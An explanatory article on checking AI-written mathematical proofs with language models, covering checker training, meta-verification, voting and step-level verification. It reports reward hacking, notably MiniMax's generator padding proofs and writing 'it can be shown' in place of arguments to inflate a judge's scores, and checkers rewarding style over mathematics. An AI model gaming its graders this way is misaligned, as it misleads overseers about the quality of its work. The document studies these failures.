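# Using more compute to check AI proofs of open mathematical problems, and the limits of self-checking

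## What can a proof be checked against when nobody knows the answer?

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads, step by step, from axioms and known results to a new statement. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs for open problems, which are questions whose solution nobody knows. Experts can check these proofs, but slowly, and there are many to read. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026 alone, about half of them still unverified. Researchers therefore often have a language model check a proof, sometimes the same model that wrote it. This is self-checking. It uses computation instead of expert time, and anyone with the budget can repeat it dozens of times. It is less clear how much the repeated checks should increase confidence in the proof.

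In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave recent GPT models 200 conjectures drawn at random from new mathematics papers. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved. The models produced 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, which are cases where a conjecture fails. A new instance of the same model then reviewed each result and passed 84% of them. Jenne and colleagues checked the reviews for obvious problems but did not attempt true verification, which they say would need experts. It is therefore unknown how many of the 125 results are correct.

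### Answer keys, marking schemes and neither

In competition mathematics, solutions can usually be checked against a known answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents two tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. One has 400 problems with short answers. A program extracts the final answer from a model's solution and compares it with the key, and its results matched those of human graders on 791 of 800 solutions. The other test has 60 problems that require a full proof. The grader reads the whole argument and gives it 0 to 7 points, using a reference solution and marking guidelines. This is harder than comparing final answers, and although Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader for proofs too, they relied on human experts for their main results.

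Benchmarks with known answers can contain errors, and so can human grading. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed FrontierMath, its own collection of very hard problems with known answers, and found errors in 42% of the problems (cited in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, 2026). In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), thirteen judges with olympiad backgrounds graded about 5,000 model-written proofs, often with an official solution beside them. Two judges grading the same proof agreed about 90% of the time, which implies that each judge was wrong on roughly one proof in twenty.

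An open problem has no answer key or marking scheme. Liu points out that every contest problem has a solution, whereas a research question may have none within reach of known methods, or may even be undecidable from the standard axioms. Someone reading a proof of a conjecture, unlike a contest marker, doesn't know whether the statement is true, and the 70 counterexamples in the random sample suggest that this doubt is serious.

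### A true theorem with a bad proof

The obvious fallback is to look at where the argument ends up and ask whether that is right. Consider this proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers:

> Multiply together the first *n* primes and add 1. The result is always a prime, and it is larger than all the primes that went into it. So the list of primes never ends.

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, but the argument above is wrong because it claims that multiplying the first *n* primes and adding 1 always gives a prime. For *n* from 1 to 5 the results are 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2311, which are all prime, but for *n* = 6 the result is 30031, which is 59 × 509. A small repair is to replace the false claim with the fact that dividing the new number by any of the first *n* primes leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors are all missing from that list.

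A checker that looked only at the conclusion would give this proof full marks. A checker that tried the first five cases might do the same, and so might one that knew Euclid's argument well enough to read the incorrect sentence as the correct step.

Models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a correct proof as well as a correct final answer, accuracy fell by 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3. Those models date from 2025, and the problem may be easing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models. But in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues still found that models that fail to solve a problem often produce "elegant-looking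 but incorrect proofs". The researchers chose problems with known answers partly to make judging easier, but they still added a second check to weed out solutions that were incomplete or right by luck.

Many theorems, such as "There are infinitely many primes", have no numerical answer to compare. The question already contains the statement to be proved, so every attempt ends with the same line, whether or not the proof is correct.

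### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

When nobody knows the answer, only the argument itself can be checked. The model that writes the proof is called the generator, and the model that judges it is called the checker. One model can do both. Test-time compute is the computation either one uses after training. A laboratory can use it to make longer attempts at a proof, make more attempts, or check each attempt more times.

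A checker can pass an invalid proof, which is a false acceptance, or turn away a valid one, which is a false rejection. (Published names for these errors clash. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, call the acceptance of a wrong answer a false positive, while Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, call the acceptance of a flawed proof a false negative.)

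On an open problem, false acceptance is more dangerous than false rejection. Another check or another attempt may rescue a valid proof that was rejected, but once a wrong proof is accepted, the search stops and other people may start to build on the result. Nie and colleagues add that unsolved questions can look easier than they are, which can lead models to produce, and then approve, nonsense that looks promising. They also point out that every accepted answer goes on to a human expert, whose time is scarce.

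Their own data show how bad this can get. They collected unsolved questions from the Stack Exchange websites and, to find a good checker for them, first tried out candidates on a hard exam with known answers. The most precise checker combined two models of the time, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accepted an answer only if both approved. On 500 answers (answers to exam questions, not proofs) the percentages that Nie and colleagues report work out as follows:

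| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (65) | 16 | 49 (false rejections) |
| Wrong answers (435) | 24 (false acceptances) | 411 |

The checker accepted only 24 of 435 wrong answers, or under 6%. Yet 24 of the 40 answers it accepted were wrong, because wrong answers far outnumbered right ones. On the unsolved questions, people were able to examine accepted answers to 91 questions and confirmed ten, six of them in mathematics. A stronger generator would produce fewer wrong answers, so a larger share of the accepted ones would be right, but we should still expect most attempts at hard open problems to fail.

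The table also shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. This checker's verdicts were right 85.4% of the time, but a useless checker that rejected every proof would have scored 87%, with no false acceptances.

### Is checking really easier than writing?

Self-checking is based on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one, which is true for some problems. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a while to solve but moments to check. It also gives counterexamples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

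Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trace the computational form of this asymmetry to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They write that for many problems finding a solution is "provably harder" than checking one, but this claim is too strong because P versus NP is still open. P versus NP also concerns problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and exactly, and it is not obvious that a proof in English can be checked that way.

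Researchers call the advantage of checking over writing the generation-verification gap. Loosely, checking has to be more reliable than writing if it is to help. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this precise. Take the average quality of what a generator *f* produces, and write it *J*(*f*). Now let a checker *g* score the outputs, give more weight to those it scores well (or simply discard the rest), and take the average again. The gap is the improvement:

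gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* reweighted by *g*'s scores) − *J*(*f*)

In the table above, 13% of all the answers were right, compared with 40% of the accepted ones, a gap of 27 percentage points. A positive gap means only that checking helps, and most of the accepted answers here were still wrong.

Not every model has such a gap. Song and colleagues show that the gap is positive whenever the weights derived from the checker's scores rise and fall with the true quality of the generator's outputs. On school and competition problems, with each model checking its own solutions, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less under nearly every method of checking, although they solved a fair number of the problems. Song and colleagues also found that, for a fixed checker, the gap narrows as the generator gets stronger, so better models may not make the difficulty disappear. One plausible reason for the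 narrowing is that a strong generator's remaining mistakes are subtle.

In a formal proof, the author writes every step in an artificial language such as Lean, and a small program checks each step mechanically. A proof that passes is a correct proof of the formal statement, but that statement may not match what the mathematician meant.

According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), formal proofs are easy to verify because they are unambiguous and modular, but most proofs, especially AI-written ones, are neither. Prose proofs leave out steps, so when the author writes "it follows that", the checker has to work out whether it does. In the worst case, this is as hard as writing that part of the proof from scratch, and having just read a persuasive wrong argument makes it harder. Naik and colleagues examined flawed contest proofs that models had passed and found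 two kinds of failure. Sometimes the checker repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. Sometimes it supplied a missing justification itself without mentioning that the proof lacked one, much as a reader who knows Euclid might do with the argument about primes.

Stronger models still accept invalid proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts marked 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, and various models then judged the same proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, accepted 26.7% of the invalid ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62.1%. Both models now have successors, and these are not rates for typical proofs, because the benchmark deliberately kept proofs plausible enough to leave a screening model uncertain. But plausible wrong proofs are the ones to worry about on an open problem. A model that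 writes proofs well may also check them badly. On the undergraduate problems, Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best writer of proofs in the comparison, and it accepted more invalid proofs than any other model.

### Surviving the search for faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, start from this weakness. They name the lack of a generation-verification gap in ordinary-language proofs as an obstacle to further progress, and their model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an attempt to create one by training a checker to find faults. They base the attempt on three observations:

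1. People can find faults in a proof without a reference solution.
2. A proof is more likely to be valid if nobody can find a fault in it despite more and more checking.
3. The effort it takes to find a real fault is an indication of the proof's quality.

It seems clear that people can find faults in a proof unaided. Journal referees do it routinely, as does anyone who works out the sixth case of the prime recipe. The effort needed to find a fault is a less reliable guide to a proof's quality, since a muddled proof may hide its mistake better than a clear one, but the link only has to hold roughly to be useful in training.

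The claim about surviving more checks is the one that matters for open problems, and it needs testing. A weak form of it is hard to deny, since a pass is some evidence for a proof if the checker is at all more likely to object to a bad proof than to a good one. How much a sixty-fourth pass adds to the previous sixty-three depends on the mistake. If each reading has a one-in-ten chance of catching it, many readings will very probably catch it. But if the generator wrongly treats the product of the first *n* primes plus 1 as always prime, and the checker, being the same model, does so too, the checker will approve the proof all sixty-four times. A shared blind spot is an error like this, which the generator makes and the checker misses however many times it reads the proof.

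Shao and colleagues do offer evidence for their claim. Their model stopped work on a problem once a proof had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and human experts then marked the best proofs. Every problem that the experts counted as fully solved had a proof that passed all the checks. On the others, the model could usually identify the real faults in its own attempt. All the problems came from contests (the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates), so solutions existed and the experts could tell whether a proof was correct.

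## How can a model learn to find faults in a proof without a reference solution?

A model can learn to check proofs without a reference solution by training on proofs that experts have graded. Shao and colleagues trained their checker by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. The details of the reward matter a great deal because the model learns whatever earns it, which may not be what its designers intended.

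### Learning from experts' scores

The problems came from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 of them, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its drafts were short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the results:

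- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has small errors or leaves out details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

The checker sees the problem, the proof and these scoring rules. It writes an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score, *s*′. If the expert's score was *s*, the reward is

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

The checker gets a reward of 1 for matching the expert's score, 0.5 for missing it by one level, and 0 for passing a proof that the expert scored 0. An answer in the wrong format also gets 0.

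One of the scoring rules suits contests better than research. To score 1, a proof that relies on a result from a published paper must also prove that result. Proofs of open problems nearly always build on published theorems, so a checker that applied this rule literally would reject most of them.

### The right score for the wrong reason

The reward depends only on the score, so a checker can earn the full reward even when its criticism is false. Suppose an expert gives a score of 0 to the faulty proof that there are infinitely many primes. A checker that also gives 0 earns the full reward whether it cites the counterexample 30031 = 59 × 509 or wrongly objects that the first *n* primes might not include 2, so training would encourage both criticisms equally.

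Models often reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason, which can lead its author to repair the wrong step. Kong and colleagues tested eleven models on proofs that experts had annotated. They first counted every rejection of an invalid proof as a success, then counted only the rejections where the model's reasons agreed with the experts'. The success rate was 12.3 percentage points lower on average under the second count. For GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons.

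Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, which checks whether the faults that a checker reports are real. Experts scored a set of the checker's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. It gives an analysis 0 if none of the reported faults are real and 0.5 if only some are. It gives 1 if they are all real, the analysis describes them accurately, and the score it gave the proof fits them. The checker's new reward is the old one multiplied by this rating. The complaint about the missing 2 now earns 1 × 0 = 0, and the factorisation of 30031 still earns 1.

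With this reward, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's own scores remained as accurate as before. But the checker was trained to raise the meta-verifier's score, so that score could have risen even if the checker had only learned what the meta-verifier tends to rate highly. Expert ratings would have been better evidence.

Kong and colleagues ran a more independent test, using 94 proofs held out of training. They trained one checker with a reward for the verdict alone and another with a reward for both the verdict and the reasons. The first accepted 32.7% of the invalid proofs and the second 27.9%, compared with 48.4% for the model before training. The five-point difference between the two checkers is in the expected direction but amounts to only a handful of proofs. Both checkers also rejected about a third of the valid proofs,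 up from a quarter before training.

DeepSeek's meta-verifier judges only the faults that an analysis reports. Its instructions tell it to treat an analysis that finds nothing wrong as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof, so only the expert's score penalises a missed error. If 60% of a batch of proofs are fatally flawed, 40% are valid, and the checker cannot tell which are which, passing them all earns 0.4 on average. Rejecting them all earns 0.6 times the average quality rating, which is more than 0.4 only if the rating is above two-thirds. That is unlikely for a checker that cannot say where the errors are. The reward thus discourages invented faults, but it also pushes an unsure checker towards accepting proofs, and wrongly accepting a proof is the more dangerous mistake on an open problem. Kong and colleagues avoid this by having their meta-verifier compare each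 analysis with an expert's list of the actual errors, so an omission lowers the rating. This required experts to annotate about 2,000 proofs. The researchers added about 1,200 valid proofs with less expert work, by having models repair flawed ones along the lines the experts suggested and having strong models check the repairs.

### Paying the author to admit errors

DeepSeekMath-V2 also trains a proof generator, using the checker's score as the reward. When Shao and colleagues had the generator write and assess a proof in the same answer, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the separate checker easily found flaws. The generator could improve a proof when given outside criticism, but it did not assess its own work as rigorously as the checker did.

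They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof, then an analysis of that proof with a score *s*′. The checker scores the proof *s*, and a quality rating *q* for the self-analysis comes from meta-verification. The reward is

0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *q*

The following cases assume that the self-analysis gets full marks for quality (*q* = 1).

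| Checker's score for the proof | What the generator says about it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Correct" (1) | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | Fatally flawed (0), names the error | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0.5 | "Correct" (1) | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Small gap (0.5), names the gap | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 1 | "Correct" (1) | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| 1 | Fatally flawed (0), names an error that the checker missed | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |

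If a proof fails, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting the failure and zero for falsely claiming success. A correct proof still receives a much larger reward than an admitted failure, so the generator's best policy is to find and repair its errors before it answers.

In the last case, where the generator notices a real error that the checker has overlooked, reporting it lowers the reward by 0.24, because the reward depends on whether the self-assessment matches the checker's opinion, not on whether it is correct. Shao and colleagues aim to teach generators to "evaluate proofs as the verifier does", which would include missing the errors that the verifier misses. The two models are closely related anyway, since in each round of training the generator starts as a copy of the checker, and the next round's checker starts from a model that combines the abilities of both. The generator's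 instructions include the warning "If you cheat, we will know", which is untrue whenever the checker misses the error.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely followed DeepSeek's design to train versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model to write olympiad proofs, but they set the two reward weights to 1 and 0, so the generator got no reward for assessing its own proofs. Separate sessions check the proofs instead.

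Training a model only to solve problems may do little to improve its judgement of solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this training with training to judge solutions, using small models and problems with known answers. The models then judged solutions written by another model. The smallest model judged 45.6% of them correctly before training, 46.0% after learning to solve problems and 62.3% after learning to judge solutions. On the largest of the three models, however, the two kinds of training gave almost the same result, at 68.8% and 69.5%. Learning to judge solutions also improved the models' problem solving about as much as learning to solve problems did.

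### Labels without experts

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to spot, and experts need longer to mark each proof. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the marking:

1. The checker writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs *m* meta-checks. The analysis counts as confirmed if most of them agree that the fault is real.
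3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis has reported a genuine fault, the proof gets the label 1. In all other cases the researchers discard the proof or pass it to an expert.

The procedure relies on two ideas, that more analyses give more chances to catch an error and that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figure for the agreement and no values for *n*, *m* and *k*.

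If all *n* analyses miss an error in a proof, the proof is labeled 1 and enters the training data as an example of a valid proof. If one of the checker's attempts in the next round happens to find the error and correctly scores the proof 0, its reward is 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, while attempts that overlook the error receive the full reward of 1. Training then makes the checker even less likely to find the error. Wrong labels from human experts would have the same effect, but there is less reason to expect experts to miss the same errors as the checker.

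The checker has the most to learn from errors that its repeated analyses tend to miss. If a single analysis has a 1% chance of spotting an error, 32 analyses will all miss it about 72% of the time, and they will always miss an error that falls in a blind spot they share.

Moshkov and colleagues found a flawed proof that three versions of Nemotron had each read eight times, giving it full marks in all 24 readings. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument about permuting columns, and an explicit counterexample refuted its conclusion. If the automatic procedure had used those 24 readings as its analyses, the proof would have become a training example of correct mathematics.

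Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, obtain labels from Lean instead. A Claude model writes each step of a proof in both English and Lean, without feedback from Lean. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. The English steps before the first failure are labelled correct, and the failing step and everything after it are labelled incorrect. A coding error can also make Lean reject a step whose mathematics is correct, so a second model sorts the failures, and the researchers keep a failed proof only if its first error appears to be mathematical. This gave them 10,634 labelled proofs without any human marking. The checker trained on these proofs reads only the English.

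Training on the labels helps a model check other proofs. On olympiad proofs graded by people, it raised a small Qwen model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on valid and on invalid proofs, from 53.8% to 66.4%. Guessing would give 50%, and a copy trained only to solve problems scored 52.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% without special training for the task, so the small checker is still far behind the best general models.

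When Lean-based labels are wrong, they tend to mark a sound proof as incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of 52 proofs labeled "correct", but found no error in 20 of 47 labeled "incorrect". The researchers then removed the least reliable categories of error, but even in the two largest categories they kept, Claude judged 13 of every 30 supposedly faulty steps to be sound. A checker that learns from such labels may become too strict. Mistakes in DeepSeek's automatic labels are more likely to make a checker too lenient, because "incorrect" requires a confirmed fault, while "correct" requires only that none was found. For open problems, a checker that is too strict is better than one that is too lenient, but the Lean method needs a formal statement of every theorem, and most of the statements used here come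 from contests.

### Mathematics or style?

A checker can agree with experts' scores without following the mathematics, because it may have learned what bad proofs usually look like. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia and the University of British Columbia, shows how well a checker can do by judging appearances. It uses about 290 contest proofs from the collection by Dekoninck and colleagues, in which human graders agree with one another 90.4% of the time.

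Mahdavi and colleagues first had a small language model convert each problem and its proof into a list of numbers, a standard way of summarising a text. They then trained a very simple neural network to predict the experts' verdict from those numbers. It was right 75.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model of the time that actually read the proofs, managed 70.6%. Next they tried a rule that involves no learning at all:

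- If the problem contains the word "triangle", call the proof incorrect.
- Otherwise, if there are three hyphens in a row, call it correct.
- Otherwise, call it incorrect.

This rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. It works because the models that wrote the proofs often failed at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separated sections with rows of hyphens. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model on their own labels and raised its accuracy on the same test from 70.7% to 83.8%. They cautioned that it might do worse on proofs from other sources, since the training and test proofs came from the same source. It is also unclear from the score alone how much of the gain came from patterns like the ones this rule uses.

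To test whether a checker learns to judge mathematics or only style, Mahdavi and colleagues trained a mid-sized Qwen model on the same collection, rewarding it only for the right verdict. On 204 contest proofs graded by people, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% before training to 54% after. The researchers also tested the model on 19 hard problems with numerical answers. For each problem they assembled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so that the checker could not infer correctness from the topic or from the habits of the model that wrote them. On this test, the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer went from 60.4% to 62.6%, a change within the noise.

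The trained checker was much stricter, accepting only 17% of the solutions with right answers, compared with 67% before. Some of those rejections may have been justified, because a right answer can come from bad reasoning. But a wrong answer always involves a mistake, so a checker that had become better at finding mistakes should have accepted a smaller proportion of wrong answers. Changing the instructions had a similar effect to training. With a stricter prompt and no training, 58% of the contest proofs the model accepted were valid. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that training mainly calibrated the checker and taught it to notice faults of presentation such as missing justifications.

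The experiment trained one model from 2025 on about 3,000 proofs, some of them wrongly labelled, and did not reward it for giving good reasons. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that harder proofs and longer training might produce real gains in mathematical judgement. The experiment shows that a better score on graded proofs is weak evidence of better mathematical judgement, but it is too limited to show that DeepSeek's checker learned only style.

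The newer Nemotron models raise the same doubt. Moshkov and colleagues compared the standard version with two specialised ones. Each model read a proof eight times, and the proof was accepted only if every reading gave it full marks. A jury of three other companies' models decided which proofs counted as correct.

| Nemotron version | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
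| Standard | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned on model-written proofs, checks and meta-checks | 4.5% | 69.1% |

False acceptances fell sharply, but false rejections roughly tripled. When Moshkov and colleagues pooled the two specialised versions and required only 12 approvals out of 16, the pair accepted 25.4% of the invalid proofs and rejected 30.9% of the valid ones, not far from the standard version's error rates. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from stricter judging, although the margins of error are too wide to rule out some real gain in skill.

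### Taking the lowest of three scores

If a checker rewards style, a generator that trains against it will drift towards that style. The Chinese company MiniMax watched this happen. In its M2 generation of models, a single judge with a marking scheme supplied the reward, and the training scores kept rising. According to MiniMax's *MaxProof*, the company's own account of the work, much of the apparent progress was false:

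- The share of proofs that scored at least 0.7 in training but no more than 0.3 from an independent scorer grew from 2.9% to 8.0%.
- The typical proof grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters.
- Proofs opening with "We are given" went from 10% to 90% of the total.
- At difficult points, the generator learned to write phrases such as "it can be shown" in place of an argument.

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for the next generation, M3, designed to keep false acceptances low. Simple rules first give zero to obviously defective answers, such as extremely long ones. A model then rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format, so that headings and opening phrases cannot raise its score. Three judges score the result, using two different models between them. Some have a marking scheme, while others look for errors without one. The reward is the lowest of the three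 scores, so a proof given 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 earns 0.2, although the average is 0.63.

MiniMax accepts that this slows training and rejects more valid proofs. It argues that a false rejection wastes one good attempt, while a false acceptance teaches the generator to produce more proofs of the same bad kind, a problem that grows as training continues. This seems right, and the M2 figures support it, but MiniMax's account gives no comparable false-acceptance rate for M3.

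DeepSeek relied on one line of checkers and retrained it as the generator improved. MiniMax's own models were not yet good enough at checking, so it instead used three leading outside models as judges. Taking the lowest of the three scores helps when only one judge detects an error, but not when all three miss it.

MiniMax also trained its own checker and rewarded it for more than the verdict, because a model could learn to guess verdicts from surface patterns. Naming the right errors accounts for 0.7 of the reward and the verdict for 0.3, so a correct verdict with invented errors earns at most 0.3. (Under DeepSeek's multiplied reward, it earns nothing.) But the reference errors and verdicts come from the same three judges, again by taking the lowest score, so if all three missed an error, the new checker learns that the proof is correct.

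## What does extra compute buy when it is spent on checking?

Once a checker has been trained, making its verdicts more reliable takes more computation. Having it reread the whole proof repeatedly and counting the verdicts soon stops helping. Having it search the proof piece by piece for possible errors, then test each error it suspects separately, helps considerably more, but it still accepts many invalid proofs at research level.

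### Counting verdicts

A language model's output is partly random, so it can give different verdicts when it checks the same proof twice. The simplest remedy is to run the check many times and take the majority verdict or average the scores.

Shi and Jin (2025) trained Heimdall, a checker developed at ByteDance, to judge whether a solution's final answer is right. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers, Heimdall was right 94.5% of the time with a single reading and 97.5% with a vote over many readings. On the 2025 contest, voting levelled off at about 96%. Shi and Jin attribute the remaining failures to a bias in the model that more computation does not remove. Heimdall also failed on problems that were not among the hardest, including 17 times out of 64 on one that the solving model got right in 67% of its attempts.

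Voting helps only to a limited extent because the result converges on the verdict the checker gives most often. If the checker catches a certain error in 70% of its readings, a majority vote over 15 independent readings will catch it about 95% of the time. If the checker catches the error in only 30% of its readings, the same vote will catch it about 5% of the time, far less often than a single reading would.

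Gains from repeated checking level off for proofs too. When Mahdavi and colleagues used a model's average score to pick the best of several proofs, the choice improved up to about 32 judgements per proof, then stopped improving. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests verdicts on single proofs. It uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, and allows it to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs. When the number of readings rose from 16 to 64, the share of invalid proofs the model rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on one test set and stayed at 35.6% on another.

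A checker much stronger than the generator may still pass flawed proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that the weaker gpt-oss-120b had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. Neither taking a majority vote over five readings nor showing GPT-5 a correct solution fixed this.

### One objection is enough

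One real error is enough to show that a proof is flawed, but a reader who finds no error may have missed one. A majority vote ignores this difference because it gives objections and passes equal weight. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, therefore reject a proof as soon as any reading reports an error.

The table shows how often each rule would reject a proof if the readings were independent.

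| | One reading | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 | Any of 5 | Any of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof, error noticed in 30% of readings | 30% | 16% | 5% | 83% | 99.5% |
| Valid proof, false alarm in 5% of readings | 5% | 0.1% | almost 0% | 23% | 54% |

The any-fault rule catches errors that a vote would miss, but it also turns a small false-alarm rate per check into a large one overall. Whether it is worth using depends on how often the model reports faults in correct mathematics.

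Huang and colleagues believe this is rare, because current models usually give sound reasons before they point to an error. In their tests on olympiad proofs, the any-fault rule improved steadily with more readings, while majority voting hardly changed. Nie and colleagues, however, found that with 16 readings per proof, the any-fault rule rejected more than 10% of the valid proofs at both undergraduate competition level and research level, whether the checker was gpt-oss-120b or GPT-5-mini. But on Hard2Verify, a set of model-written contest proofs, GPT-5-mini under the same rule rejected 82.9% of the invalid proofs and none of the valid ones.

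One possible explanation is the style of the valid proofs. In the undergraduate set, the valid proofs are official solutions, which people write concisely for other mathematicians, and a strict reader can find something missing in almost any concise proof. Models usually spell out more steps. If this explanation is right, the any-fault rule will do worst on proofs written like research papers, which leave out a lot of detail.

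Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that at least one of the model's readings of a proof often found the real mistake even when most missed it. So they had the model compare its own judgements and choose the best one instead of taking a vote. With gpt-oss-120b checking 204 contest proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 46% to 54%, while the share of valid proofs that were accepted fell from 99% to 91%. This modest gain suggests that the readings already contained some useful information that was lost in voting.

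### Reading in smaller pieces

A checker that rereads the whole proof may skim the same difficult line every time. Giving it a few lines at a time makes it concentrate on them. Huang and colleagues combine this with the any-fault rule in a method they call progressive verification. The checker reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, stopping as soon as it reports an error. With *n* levels this takes at most 2^*n* − 1 checks, and an obviously bad proof needs only one.

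On 300 olympiad proofs graded by people, GPT-5-mini with up to seven such checks accepted 16% of the invalid proofs, compared with about 32% implied by its scores for a single ordinary reading. False rejections rose from 8% to 14%. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of the proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected against the human grade. In ten, it had found a critical error that the graders had missed. Six of the other objections concerned minor faults, and only four were nonsense. For a small Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The benchmark therefore overstates how often strict checking makes a good model reject valid proofs, but much less so for a weak model.

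Splitting a proof into single steps has given conflicting results. Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b divide 429 contest proofs into steps, judge each step, and accept a proof only if every step passed.

| | Whole proof | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs that were valid (precision) | 73.6% | 89.4% |
| Valid proofs that were accepted (recall) | 78.5% | 36.4% |
| All verdicts that were right | 89.1% | 85.1% |

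Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that step-by-step checking does not improve performance, which seems too harsh a judgement for open problems. Judging by the percentages, false acceptances fell from about 8% of the invalid proofs to just over 1%, and someone who fears false acceptance above all might prefer the method for that reason. But it also rejected nearly two-thirds of the valid proofs, and valid proofs of open problems are scarce.

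Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, reports a gain. The test used 21 proofs from First Proof, a set of problems that mathematicians took from their own current research. Sun's agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, does not simply ask whether a step is right. It tries to write the step out in full, and for each step it records:

- the definitions and earlier results that the step takes from the proof itself
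- the outside theorems it uses, with a proof or exact source for each
- the routine reasoning that connects them to the conclusion

The agent leaves open any step it cannot complete. It marks a step as flawed only when it can name a specific error, and then checks whether the error is real. It accepts the proof once it has verified every step, and rejects it after a confirmed flaw or five restarts without progress.

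The results below are averages over three runs. To count as a success, a rejection also had to locate the error correctly.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 |
| The same, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

Sun's agent rejected every invalid proof, including one that all the other methods accepted in every run. Its three false rejections involved unstated conventions. For example, one proof divided by the diagonal entries of a positive semi-definite matrix. Specialists assume these entries are positive in this setting, but the agent rejected the proof because the strict definition allows them to be zero.

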